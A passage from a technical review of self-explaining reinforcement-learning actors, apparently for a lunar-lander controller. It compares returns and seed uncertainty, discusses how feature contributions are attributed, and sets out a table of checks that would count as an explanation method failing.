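| Controller | Mean return over 15 episodes |
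|---|---|
| Self-explaining actor without b | 1.805 ± 0.200 |
| Ordinary PPO actor | 1.803 ± 0.247 |
| Self-explaining actor with b | 1.780 ± 0.239 |
| Best existing hand-written rule | 1.428 ± 0.219 |

All the learned policies clearly beat the hand-written rule, and returns fell as λ increased. The comparison among the learned policies is less precise. If the ± figures are standard deviations over episodes, the difference between the top two has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.16, so the test could have missed a loss of up to 9 per cent. The paper describes only one training run for each version, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

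The form guarantees that the contributions and b add up exactly to the action's score, but the split isn't unique, as with the sound explanations of Lin and colleagues. For f = x₁x₂, the network could give all the credit to the first input by setting the weights to x₂ and 0, or to the second by setting them to 0 and x₁. An input of 0, such as one for a missing connection, always contributes nothing, even if the network uses it to compute θ(x).

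Nowosadko and colleagues acknowledge that this network remains opaque. It has three hidden layers of 256 units and over 135,000 weights and biases, which makes it much larger than the lander's whole policy. Within each linear region r, an ordinary ReLU actor also computes its commands as W_r x + b_r, and the coefficients W_r are the true sensitivities throughout that region. In a self-explaining actor, the coefficients θ(x) match the sensitivities only where θ(x) barely changes, which the penalty encourages.

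Nowosadko and colleagues also averaged the contributions over many decisions, comparing each with the same input's contribution to other actions. The results correlated strongly with DeepLift, which compares the network's activity with a reference state, and with the product of input and gradient. Some agreement with this product is expected, because it equals the contribution wherever θ(x) is constant. The correlation with GradSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, was weak at best, and the paper doesn't explain why.

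### Results that would count as failure

| Check | Reward components | Value estimate | Policy entropy | Input perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or simulated answer | A component's value differs from its simulated return by more than the margin of error | The estimate misses the simulated return in far more than 5 per cent of states | The logged figure differs from the entropy of the actor's full output | The effect of a tiny change differs from the Jacobian |
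| Bounds over a box | The predicted crash penalty is positive somewhere | The estimate exceeds the highest possible return | Entropy stays below the alarm threshold throughout a box of unfamiliar states | An input described as irrelevant moves the command |
| Random weights in the actor | The comparison of two given actions stays the same | The estimate stays the same | Entropy stays the same | The signed scores stay the same |
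| Addition without information | A component that no action can influence favours one action | The estimate varies with a random input | Entropy varies with a random input | An input with zero weights receives credit |
| Planted fault | After retraining with a much larger fuel penalty, fuel's share of the explanation doesn't change | The estimate stays level while a jammed engine lowers the simulated return | Entropy is no higher in the faulty runs than in normal ones | The method misses a planted switch |
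| Repeats and seeds | Critics retrained for one policy disagree as much as critics for different policies | Critics retrained for one policy rank the same states differently | A threshold that works for one seed fails for others | Repeats on one policy vary as much as results for different policies |
| Rebuilt policy | The action with the highest total often differs from the actor's | Choosing actions by the value of the next state, plus the reward, gives different commands | Not applicable, because entropy doesn't identify an action | The rebuilt commands differ from the actor's, even if the return is similar |
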